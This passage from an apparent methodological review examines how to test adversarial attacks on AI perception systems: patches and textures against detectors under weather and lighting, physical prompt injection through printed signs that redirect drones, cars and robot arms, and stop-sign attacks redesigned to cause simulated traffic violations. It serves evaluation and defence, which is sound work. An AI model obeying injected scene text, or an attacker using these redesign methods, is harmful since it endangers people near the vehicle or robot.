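In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that optimises textures for three-dimensional objects under chosen weather and camera paths. They sampled 100 of 5,400 possible configurations, and in 14 of them the detector could not find the object even without an attack. They excluded these 14 and counted an attack as successful if it reduced mAP below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the other 86. Excluding the 14 makes sense for measuring the attack, but a buyer would also want to know about those failures.

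Phute and colleagues report mAP under attack because they argue that the usual attack success rate assumes the detector works perfectly without an attack. But mAP under attack also falls when darkness hides the object. Either measure should be reported with the clean result for the same condition.

### An altered stop sign in clear weather, glare and fog

In a study of vehicle perception from early 2026, researchers drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in CARLA at 30 miles per hour. They averaged the confidence of five detectors and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of the sign, 25.55 metres. In some runs they altered the sign's contrast, texture and colour.

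| Sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Clear | Above 0.75 |
| Altered | Clear, high sun | About 0.40 |
| Altered | Sun low and straight ahead | About 0.40 |
| Altered | 71% fog density, low sun | About 0.02 |

The altered sign in clear weather can be compared with the unaltered sign in the first row, which was tested in similar conditions but with a lower sun. The alteration therefore probably caused most of the drop in confidence to 0.40. The researchers do not report an unaltered sign in the same weather for the other two altered runs. Fog alone may explain much of the drop to 0.02, since their other runs show that fog also lowers confidence when the sign is unaltered and in full view.

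Comparing the altered runs with one another shows only how weather affects an altered sign. Glare made no difference at the stopping distance, but the researchers present the glare run as evidence of extreme vulnerability to the combination of glare and an altered sign. They placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon for this run, a setting they describe elsewhere as night, so the term "glare" may not be accurate.

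The missing matching runs may well exist in the data, because the researchers say they tested all combinations of weather and obstruction. Their first set of 972 runs combined five weather settings, at three levels each, with either a clear view of the sign or one of three kinds of obstruction.

One of those obstructions, a parked ambulance, shows how a failing baseline can hide an effect. With the ambulance partly covering the sign, confidence at the stopping distance was close to zero in good weather and about 0.05 in heavy rain. The researchers attribute the poor result in rain to the rain and the ambulance together, but at that distance the ambulance alone was enough to cause it. The effect of rain is clearer in the distance at which confidence reached 0.75, which was about 13.5 metres in good weather and 11 to 12 metres in rain, a delay of roughly 2 metres. When a yes-or-no score has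 hit its limit, a graded one such as the distance of first detection may still show a change.

### Controls in every kind of weather

The harmless stand-in also has to appear in every condition, because its effect can change with the weather as much as the attack's can. In a second experiment, Phute and colleagues put several textures on a simulated car and ran the DETR detector in nine kinds of weather, using a fixed camera. The table gives mAP for the car. CAMOU and FCA are camouflage patterns from earlier papers, and the last column is for a texture the researchers optimised against DETR.

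| Weather | Normal paint | Random | CAMOU | FCA | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
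| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The column for the random texture is needed to interpret FCA's results. FCA fails at noon and works perfectly at night, but a random texture also hides the car at night, so the night result is no evidence that FCA's particular pattern matters. The pattern clearly matters in light and medium fog, where the random texture has no effect. In heavy fog, CAMOU degrades detection less than random paint does.

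The optimised texture hides the car in all nine conditions. Phute and colleagues call this weather-invariant suppression, which fairly describes the texture's total effect. However, its advantage over a random texture accounts for that whole effect at noon and disappears at night, when a random texture hides the car just as well.

The values near 0 and 1 come from one car seen by a stationary camera, so each may depend on a single borderline view. The researchers also used the detector's own output on the normally painted car as the correct answer. The column of ones therefore results largely from that choice and cannot show how much night or fog harms detection without an attack.

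The threat model includes whether the attacker may re-optimise for the weather. In the 100 sampled configurations, Phute and colleagues optimised each texture for the weather in which they tested it, and found no significant effect of weather on success. With only about 11 configurations for each kind of weather, they could have missed a moderate effect. A painted car keeps the same pattern from noon to night, so the fixed-texture experiment is more relevant to physical attacks.

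### Light and colour in a 2024 laboratory study

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested printed patches in an indoor scene with household objects and a picture of a person. They fixed the camera's exposure and used a coloured lamp. One patch was meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene, and the other had to overlap its target.

The first patch stopped working when the picture became overexposed. The mAP then matched that of the scene without a patch, so the light had removed the attack's effect without degrading the detector. Some colours of light also disabled the patch.

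Brightness had the opposite effect on the second patch for most objects. As the light rose from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the patched person fell from 0.625 to 0.009. For the tennis racket, it rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. The detector may have missed the racket at 6 lux even without the patch, but the table of confidences without this patch covers only normal lighting, so the patch's effect in dim light can't be isolated.

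The researchers also tried to reproduce the coloured light digitally by training a small neural network to find the brightness, contrast, colour and saturation settings that best matched each photograph. With the first patch, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation. A tester who relied on the recoloured images would have greatly overestimated the patch's effect under the lamp. Part of the gap may come from the imitation itself, since the network learned from only 23 images and matched the photographs poorly. The gap is still a good reason to check simulated lighting against a few real photographs, with and without the patch.

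### Distance and angle in reconstructed scenes

Distance makes an object smaller in the image, so the detector tends to miss it more often even without an attack. But the patch also gets smaller and loses detail, which weakens the attack. In the physical tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. It must fall again at some greater distance, because the people become too small to detect. Only runs without the patch can show that the patch doesn't cause this later fall.

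Photographing a scene with and without a patch from hundreds of positions is slow. *AdvScene* describes a way to do most of this work on a computer, using a reconstruction of the real site. The researchers photograph the clean scene from many angles, then use 3D Gaussian splatting to turn the photographs into a three-dimensional model made of many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. They then optimise a patch for one view, the anchor view, and attach it to the object in the model.

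The researchers attach the patch by recolouring the blobs already on the object's surface and adding new ones for the pattern's fine detail. The method penalises changes outside the patch and keeps the new blobs close to the surface, so that the patch doesn't float in front of the object when the camera moves. The software can render the scene with and without the patch from the same camera position, which gives a well-matched pair for every view.

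The researchers vary nine aspects of the camera, including distance, direction, tilt and zoom. They test 91 values of each aspect with three noise variants, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. They change only one aspect at a time, so these tests cannot show how, for example, distance and angle interact. Lighting and weather stay as they were in the original photographs.

To check the method, they printed patches, attached them to seven objects such as road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. A patch succeeded if it made an image classifier give one particular wrong label. The table compares the success rates in the photographs, in renderings from the same positions, and in images made by a simpler method that warps the flat patch and pastes it onto a clean rendering.

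| Distance | Angle from the front | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
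| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

A fixed patch worked in fewer than half of the photographs, and its success rate ranged from almost zero to about two thirds. At a steep angle, it failed completely at close range but not at 1 to 3 metres. This could be a strong interaction between distance and angle, or the groups may contain different mixtures of the seven objects pooled in the table.

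The researchers report 99.30% agreement between photographs and renderings because the overall rates differ by only 0.70 points. This overstates the agreement, since the renderings overestimate success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres and errors in other groups partly cancel this out. By the same measure, the pasted patch scores 93.54%, although it is wrong by almost 60 points for close, steep views. Each photograph has a matching rendering, so the share of pairs with the same outcome would have been a better test.

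At close range, the renderings are clearly better than pasting. The researchers used them for 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset. In both, the patch generally worked best near the anchor view and lost much of its effect as the camera moved away. They restricted their main conclusions to short and medium distances, where the check went well. A car has to read a road sign from much further than 3 metres, so the driving results need physical confirmation before anyone relies on the exact rates.

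### Which conditions to test

The number of combinations grows quickly. The stop-sign study had five weather settings and four views of the sign, which required 972 runs at three levels per setting and would require 12,500 at five. Phute and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which picks a small set of combinations in which every level of every factor appears about equally often. This efficiently estimates each factor's average effect. But with nine kinds of weather and five camera paths, 100 runs provide only about two per pairing, too few to measure how weather and camera path interact.

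The right sample also depends on the purpose. To estimate average risk, the tester weights each condition by how often the system will meet it. If $w_c$ is the share of use in condition $c$, the average number of misses that the attack adds per case is

$$\sum_c w_c\,\big(p_{\text{attack},c}-p_{\text{clean},c}\big).$$

For a vehicle that spends 95% of its time in daylight and 5% in glare, the weighted average in the opening example is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 25, or about 10.8 points. Weighting the two conditions equally would give 17.5 points, which is the average for a vehicle that spends half its time in glare.

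The tester doesn't have to collect scenes in proportion to expected use. Of 400 scenes drawn that way, only 20 would be in glare. If 12% of the daylight pairs and 35% of the glare pairs are discordant, the 95% interval for the effect in glare would extend about 23 points on either side of the estimate. With 200 scenes in each condition, that margin shrinks to 7 points, while the margin for the weighted average grows only from 3.4 to 4.4 points.

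In their digital tests with weather, Woo and Lee gave each aerial image one of seven treatments with equal probability, including snow, fog, an autumn colour shift and no change. This is a reasonable stress test, but snow counts for a seventh of the resulting average, however often it snows where the system is used. A tester who assigns weather at random should draw it once per scene and apply the same draw to the clean and attacked copies. With separate draws, the copies could differ in weather as well as in the attack, the same kind of mismatch as comparing an image taken in glare with one taken in daylight.

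The worst condition matters most when an attacker can choose when to act. An attacker who can wait for a low sun will face the system in glare every time, so the relevant figure is the 25 points for glare. But a condition can also look worst partly by chance. Suppose an attack adds 10 points in each of nine kinds of weather, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the nine estimates will then be about 14.5 points on average. The tester should therefore measure the apparent worst condition again on new scenes. The tester also should not report its rate as the average, because it doesn't describe the whole set, just as a failure rate from hand-picked risky images doesn't.

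Untested conditions still count towards the average over expected use. If snow makes up 10% of expected use and the test includes none, the attack could add anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points to the failure rate in snow. That makes the overall figure uncertain by up to 10 points, and testing more scenes in sunny weather doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

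## Testing systems that read text in the scene

A vision-language model that controls a robot can read a road sign or a note on a table, and it may treat the words as an instruction. An attacker needs only a printer to exploit this, in an attack called physical prompt injection. Such attacks complicate a paired test. A grey square is not an adequate control, because a sign also adds meaning, and the right answer may depend on the sign's instruction. These models also answer in free text, often differently on each run, so the tester has to decide which answers count as the same.

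### The CHAI study

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs against three systems. A drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system, chose an action based on six photographs taken by a real car. CloudTrack, a drone tracker, looked for a police car. Each system ran once with GPT-4o and once with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

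The attacker can query the model beforehand and put a sign in view, but can't modify the software. An automated search chose the wording and colours of a sign that had to work across many images. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, attack sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, attack sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
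| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Police car search | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The denominator includes all images, even those on which the model gives the attacker's target answer without a sign. This hardly matters for GPT-4o, but InternVL gives the target answer without a sign in a third of the driving cases. If we count only the driving cases where InternVL does not give the target answer without the sign, the two driving totals are consistent with an attack success rate anywhere from 27% to 77%.

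Another weakness of the driving task is that its labels can be wrong. The researchers labelled the two drone tasks by hand, but for DriveLM they ran the system eleven times without a sign and treated its most common answer as correct. If DriveLM usually makes a bad decision at some crossing, that decision is labelled correct.

Press accounts quote higher figures. The Decoder gives 95.5% for CloudTrack, which matches the paper's introduction, but the highest CloudTrack figure in the results tables is 92.5%. For landing, the paper gives 68.1% in one passage and 72.8% in the table it cites. The mismatched numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft. The 81.8% often quoted for driving is GPT-4o's result on the images used to design the sign. Testing on the design images did little to inflate GPT-4o's results, because each sign had to work on many of them. By contrast, landing signs designed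 separately for each image succeeded 84.4% of the time on those images and 48.4% on new ones.

In another experiment, printed signs were shown to a small robot car. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on another vehicle and 92.5% with a sign standing nearby. The runs without a sign also lacked the other vehicle or the sign's support, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the object and the words. A blank board seems unlikely to have caused most of GPT-4o's increase of more than 80 percentage points. It is less clear whether one could have caused most of InternVL's increase, from 17.4% to 42.1% with the nearby sign.

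A test with digital rain has no baseline for rain without a sign. InternVL's rate for landing rose from 52.2% to 62.5% in the rain, but the rain alone may have made its choices worse.

### Signs to use as controls

A fuller test would add three harmless or simpler signs between the clean scene and the attack. The invented rates below show how often a drone picks the crowded roof.

| Condition | Crowded roof chosen | What the increase over the previous row isolates |
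|---|---|---|
| No sign | 2% | |
| Blank sign | 4% | The board, which covers part of the roof and may look like a landing pad |
| Sign with irrelevant text | 5% | The presence of writing |
| Attack words in plain style | 45% | The meaning of the words |
| Attack sign as designed | 75% | Colours, lettering and layout |

Here, a plain black-and-white sign produces more than half of the total effect, so a defence that looks for odd colours would leave most of that effect in place. All the signs should have the same size and position, and the irrelevant text should have about as many words as the attack, in letters of the same height. If the attacker also used a search to choose the words, the tester can add a plain sign with the first phrase an ordinary person would think of.

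Burbano and colleagues give one example of why style needs its own control. DriveLM ignored a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours. If a model's answers vary between runs, a single example like this could be due to chance.

*SCAM* (2025), a set of photographs with misleading words in them, comes in three versions: one with the real text, one with the words removed, and one with the words put back digitally. Comparing the first and last shows whether pasted text is a fair substitute for real writing. Some tests skip the camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), for example, adds the attacker's text directly to the list of observations the model receives, and describes its success rates as an upper bound because a real system would sometimes misread the text.

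### Printed notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, included a control with irrelevant text. They photographed a table with three baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note below the baskets carried either one of 20 attack texts or the control text, "Have a nice day!" They tested each of the 21 texts ten times with every combination of three layouts, three wordings of the command and three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

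An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note was meant to achieve. That happened in 27.0% of attack trials for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. It never happened with the friendly note or with the five attack texts that were only labels, such as "Common drop zone". The successful attacks therefore depended on the meaning of the notes. Every photograph contained a note, though, so the study can't show whether the presence of a piece of paper affects the planning.

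### Whether the model read the sign

When an attack fails, the model may have read the sign without following it, or it may not have read the sign. If the sign was too small to read, a bigger one could make the attack succeed.

Samarakoon and colleagues looked for mentions of the note in each model's explanation of its plan. They conclude that Qwen mostly overlooked the notes, and that it complied every time it mentioned one. Their figures contradict the second claim. The 100% in the paper is the share of successful attacks on Qwen in which it mentioned the note. Qwen complied in 90 trials, but it also mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the other 1,710, or about 345. It therefore complied in about 21% of the trials in which it mentioned the note. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o, which suggests that Qwen is better than both at rejecting notes. The explanations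 don't prove the first claim either, because a model can notice a note and leave it out of a short explanation.

A separate transcription is a better check. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), a study of questions about text in images, counts the relevant text as recognised only if the answer appears word for word in a second transcript, which the model produces from a different prompt. A tester can also have the model transcribe each attacked image, using a fresh session so that the request doesn't draw attention to the sign during the real task. If the model can read 60 of 100 signs and obeys 30 of those 60, the attack success rate is 30% overall and 50% among legible signs.

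### When obeying the sign is correct

Adding a patch doesn't change the right answer between the two runs of a pair, because a pedestrian in a patterned jacket is still a pedestrian, but adding a sign can. Suppose the right action at a junction is to continue, and in the second run a road worker holds up a stop sign. If the tester keeps "continue" as the right answer for both runs, they will wrongly count stopping as a harmful flip and driving through as robustness.

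The tester therefore has to write down a right answer for each condition before the test. If $r_i(\text{clean})$ and $r_i(\text{sign})$ are the right answers for scene $i$, and $f_i$ is the system's output, an error is

$$Y_i(c)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad f_i(c)\neq r_i(c), \qquad c\in\{\text{clean},\,\text{sign}\}.$$

The correct answer can also depend on the instruction. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) uses pictures of one object with the name of another written on them, and the instruction asks for either the object or the word.

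In the CHAI tasks, there is little doubt that obeying the sign is an error, since no sign makes it right to land on a crowd or drive into pedestrians. But if a car turns round at a convincing "ROAD CLOSED" sign put up by a stranger, the attacker has achieved the goal and the system has not obviously made an error, because most human drivers would turn round too. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of its household, while a car in a public street has to deal with strangers who direct traffic. It seems best to report how often the system obeys such signs without counting those cases as errors.

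A system that ignores all text would pass every test with a malicious sign and drive through every stop sign. The test therefore needs scenes in which the system should obey or at least read the text:

- For a defence against misleading text, *QuISE* (2026) counts three kinds of image as clean: those with no text, those with unrelated text, and those with text that the model must read to answer. It uses 500 examples from each of two text-reading datasets for the last kind.
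- Samarakoon and colleagues cut attack success to zero by masking all text in the image. Their sorting task never required reading, so it could not reveal the cost, and they warn that masking could harm a robot that has to read medicine labels.
- *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that is supposed to heed signs. The researchers erased instructions such as "Do Not Walk on Path" from photographs of signs, leaving only "DANGER" or "WARNING", and report that the model still understood what the signs intended.

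### Scoring answers in free text

In one CHAI run with the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation contained a warning that the car could hit a wall, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. A scorer looking for caution might call that answer safe. Only the command moves the car, so the tester should score the command, preferably after extracting it with the same program the real product uses.

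Restricting the answer format makes scoring easier. The SCAM prompt allows only "(a)" or "(b)", and Samarakoon and colleagues required separate fields for the chosen item and basket. But a forced choice between two options prevents the model from answering "I can't tell", which may be the safest answer on a road. If the real product allows that answer, the test should too, and it should count unusable output as a separate outcome.

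Text-similarity scores are risky here because they can give partial credit to an answer with the wrong meaning. *QuISE* uses one on a text-reading dataset, which is reasonable because a small spelling mistake there deserves partial credit. The score is one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text, and anything below 0.5 counts as zero. If the correct answer is "turn left", the answer "turn right" scores 0.6, because the two differ by four edits and the longer has ten characters.

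If people score the answers, they should not know which condition each answer came from. Answers often reveal the condition by mentioning the sign, so scorers should see the command without the explanation.

### Decoding and prompt wording

Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most likely next word every time. This reduces noise but can distort the measured effect. Suppose a sign raises the probability of the answer "land" from 5% to 45%, and the only other answer is "wait". At temperature 0 the model outputs "wait" with and without the sign, so the attack appears to do nothing, while a product that samples its answers would land in 45% of runs with the sign. If the sign instead raises the probability from 45% to 55%, the model at temperature 0 never lands without the sign and always lands with it. The test should use the product's temperature, with the same number of repeated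 runs in each condition.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. Samarakoon and colleagues used it and still ran every combination ten times, because the hosted models' answers varied. Their 1,800 attack trials per model are ten runs of each of 180 combinations, so they are not 1,800 independent results.

Even when both halves of a pair use the same prompt, the result may not hold for other wordings. Here is how often the printed notes succeeded with each form of the operator's command:

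| Command | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a fruit in the blue basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Place a banana in the blue basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| Sort by a stated rule, starting with a fruit | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |

Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked with the first two commands. With the third, which stated the rule and so gave the attacker something to rewrite, they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. Adding a warning to ignore text in the scene had an even larger effect, cutting the overall attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini and from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. A test run without the product's real system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

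### Clean and attacked task success in robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written task directly into robot movements. Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models in *LIBERO-VIFO*, on 40 simulated tasks with 1,347 visual cues, such as text, arrows and signs. They ran each model without a cue, with a cue that contradicted the instruction, with an instruction to follow the cue, and with a cue but no instruction. The first two result columns show how often the robot completed the instructed task, and the last two show how often it completed the task in the cue.

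| Model | No cue | Contradictory cue | Told to follow cue | Cue, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 94.6% | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 95.4% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Action-Sketcher | 96.9% | 83.6% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| InstructVLA | 95.8% | 93.0% | 50.9% | 32.2% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9% | 92.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.7% | 88.9% | 40.6% | 32.4% |

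No model completed the task in the contradictory cue, so a score based on the attacker's target would be zero throughout. Yet the cues lowered success on the assigned task by 1.8 to 13.3 points. Testing a meaningless cue of the same size would show how much of this drop comes from clutter in the image. Qian and colleagues caution that the zeros may be partly because the models follow cues poorly even when told to.

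The paper presents the last column as evidence that cues can induce robots to act without authorisation. OpenVLA-OFT's results make this doubtful, because the model never succeeded when told to follow a cue but completed 59.8% of the tasks when it had no instruction. A robot that has learned which task usually goes with a scene could complete the task without reading the cue. Runs with neither a cue nor an instruction would show whether this happened, but the main results don't include any.

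Robot studies also define "attack success rate" differently. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 clean trials and 12% of 50 trials with a patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) counts every failed run under attack, which would give an attack success rate of 88% here. *SABER* (2026) subtracts the task success rate under attack from the clean rate, which would give 60%. A conditional rate, which counts failures under attack only among trials that succeed when clean, would be at least 83%.

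*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports a conditional rate for a simulated household robot that the researchers modified to include a model that can read text. Of 1,199 tasks, the robot completed only 10 without an attack and failed only at the last step in another 49. On those 59, a sticker with the name of the wanted object made it pick up the wrong thing 40 times, or 67.8%. Leaving out the other 1,140 tasks is reasonable for attributing errors to the sticker, but the result then covers less than 5% of the tasks. The test had no blank sticker for comparison, but the robot picked up the sticker itself in 37 of the 40 cases, so an unrelated cause is unlikely.

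An attack can even appear to help when a model rarely succeeds on clean runs. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a robot model picked up a drinks can in 10% of clean runs, and two pixel attacks raised its success rate by 28 and 33 points. The researchers think the attacks disrupted whatever was making the model fail, and they left the task out of their comparison. Without the clean figure, a reader would assume from the success rates of 38% and 43% under attack that the attacks had lowered performance.

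## Measuring effects on the whole vehicle or robot

Most of the scores described so far count errors in single frames or single answers. A vehicle acts on hundreds of frames, and the software between the detector and the brakes can cancel an error or make it worse. A tracker links detections over time, so it can fill a short gap in them. A second sensor may pick up what the camera missed. A planner that brakes early leaves time to recover from an error, unlike one that brakes as late as possible. To find out whether an attack causes harm, the tester has to run the whole system and record what the vehicle does.

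### One approach to a stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs beside a real road, some clean and some altered with published attacks. We can follow one approach in detail using their detection rates for YOLOv3 and an attack called SIB.

Suppose a car drives at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs $v^2/2a$, or 15 metres, to stop. Its camera records 20 frames per second, so the car moves 67 cm between frames. Its tracker accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues take these settings from the driving system Baidu Apollo. For simplicity, the stop line is level with the sign.

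| Distance to the sign | Frames at 30 mph | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–45 m | 30 | 0–12% | 0% |
| 20–25 m | 7 | 80% | 38% |
| 15–20 m | 7 | 100% | 90% |
| 5–15 m | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 4–5 m | 1 | 100% | 94% |

Beyond 25 metres the detector misses the sign in nearly every frame, with or without the attack, but the car still has time to stop. The tracker often accepts the clean sign before 20 metres and always does so by about 17 metres. It usually has not accepted the altered sign by 20 metres, but after seven more frames, at 15 metres, it has done so in roughly nine approaches out of ten if misses are independent. In those approaches the car stops in time, even though the detector missed the altered sign in more than half of all the frames.

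Misses matter here between about 20 and 15 metres, where each one restarts the count of four. A miss at 30 metres has no effect, and one at 8 metres comes after the decision to brake. The tracker drops the sign only after six misses in a row.

A short delay at the wrong moment is costly. If the tracker accepts the sign at $d=12$ metres instead of 15, the car is only 0.2 seconds late, but it crosses the line at

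$$\sqrt{v^2-2ad}=\sqrt{13.4^2-2\times 6\times 12}\approx 6\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 13 mph.

The same tracker can also enlarge an error. Let $p$ be the chance of detecting the sign in any frame and $N_n$ the chance that $n$ frames pass without four detections in a row. Then $N_n=1$ for $n\le 3$, $N_4=1-p^4$, and after that

$$N_n=N_{n-1}-(1-p)\,p^4\,N_{n-5}.$$

The subtracted term is the chance that the first run of four ends exactly at frame $n$. For the 15 frames between 25 and 15 metres, the formula gives:

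| Share of frames missed | Approaches in which the car brakes too late |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 60% | 81% |

These figures assume that frames are independent, but real misses cluster. At the extreme, the detector either detects the sign throughout an approach or misses it throughout, so a 10% miss rate means the vehicle brakes late on 10% of approaches. A test that treats frames as independent will therefore understate the harm from weak attacks and overstate the harm from strong ones.

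### The 2023 stop-sign study

Before 2023, researchers mostly judged attacks that hide road objects by the share of frames in which the detector failed. Wang and colleagues tested whether three of these attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, would make a car run a stop sign. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that the SIB researchers had supplied.

In one study, researchers filmed each sign from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured the detection rate in nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in the SVL simulator, randomly dropping detections to match the measured rates. The car used a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard steering and speed controllers. They made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and none of the attacks caused a traffic violation.

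The strongest attack had a detector-level success rate of 71.2%, and the five combinations of attack and detector averaged about 45%. The study was a turning point because it found zero violations despite these rates. But the rates count every missed frame, including frames where the detector also misses a clean sign. The last column of the table below averages the published clean rates over the same nine ranges.

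| Detector and attack | Missed with the altered sign ("attack success") | Missed with the clean sign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

YOLOv2 does not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so most of the 71.2% attack success rate consists of misses that would have happened without the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack therefore impaired detection much less than its success rate suggests, and part of the gap between that rate and the effect on the whole vehicle comes from not comparing the results with those for a clean sign.

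The researchers found two causes in how earlier attacks were designed. First, the designs gave all sign sizes in the image equal weight, although small, distant views are the most frequent. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with width $s=fL/D$, where $f$ is the focal length, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign is close to size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. Second, the designs ignored braking distance, so much of the design effort went to views from which the car could no longer stop.

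Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to match how large objects appear from a moving car and to focus on the distances that determine whether the car stops.

| Detector and attack | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
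| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. Either change alone produced a rise of less than 30 points. (The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph needed a further adjustment to the pattern.) The original attack on YOLOv2 and the redesigned attack on YOLOv3 had almost the same overall success rate per frame, 71.2% and 70.4%, but at 25 mph the original caused no violations and the redesigned one caused them in 40% of runs. At the distances that matter for stopping, their per-frame success rates were 33.1% and 65.6%.

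The main claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole car needs qualifying. Ten runs without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The redesign table also omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because the researchers kept only the combinations of model and speed in which the car never ran the clean sign.

Gentler braking changes the result too. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph led to violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The stopping distance grew from about 20 to 36 metres, and at 36 metres YOLOv5 often misses a clean sign. The paper gives no clean runs for these settings, so some of the violations might have occurred without the attack.

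An earlier attack did lead to collisions when the target was a pedestrian. A published adversarial T-shirt pattern, unmodified, led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. Again, the paper reports no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

### Attacks that reach the vehicle

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level attacks, which make a model's output wrong, from system-level attacks, which make the vehicle break a functional or safety requirement. The review screened 9,748 papers from 2017 to early 2024 and kept 21, of which 18 concern cars and 3 concern drones. Most tests took place in simulation, though some used a real Tesla.

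The taxonomy is useful for choosing which outcomes to record. Wrong steering predictions tend to take the vehicle out of its lane or off the road, while missed or invented objects lead to crashes and sudden braking. The researchers excluded every paper that reported no vehicle failure, so the collection cannot show how often an attack succeeds against a model without causing the vehicle to fail. The collection has about as many attacks on vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor as on vehicles with one kind, but because of the same exclusion, this does not show that extra sensors fail to help.

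### After the first different action

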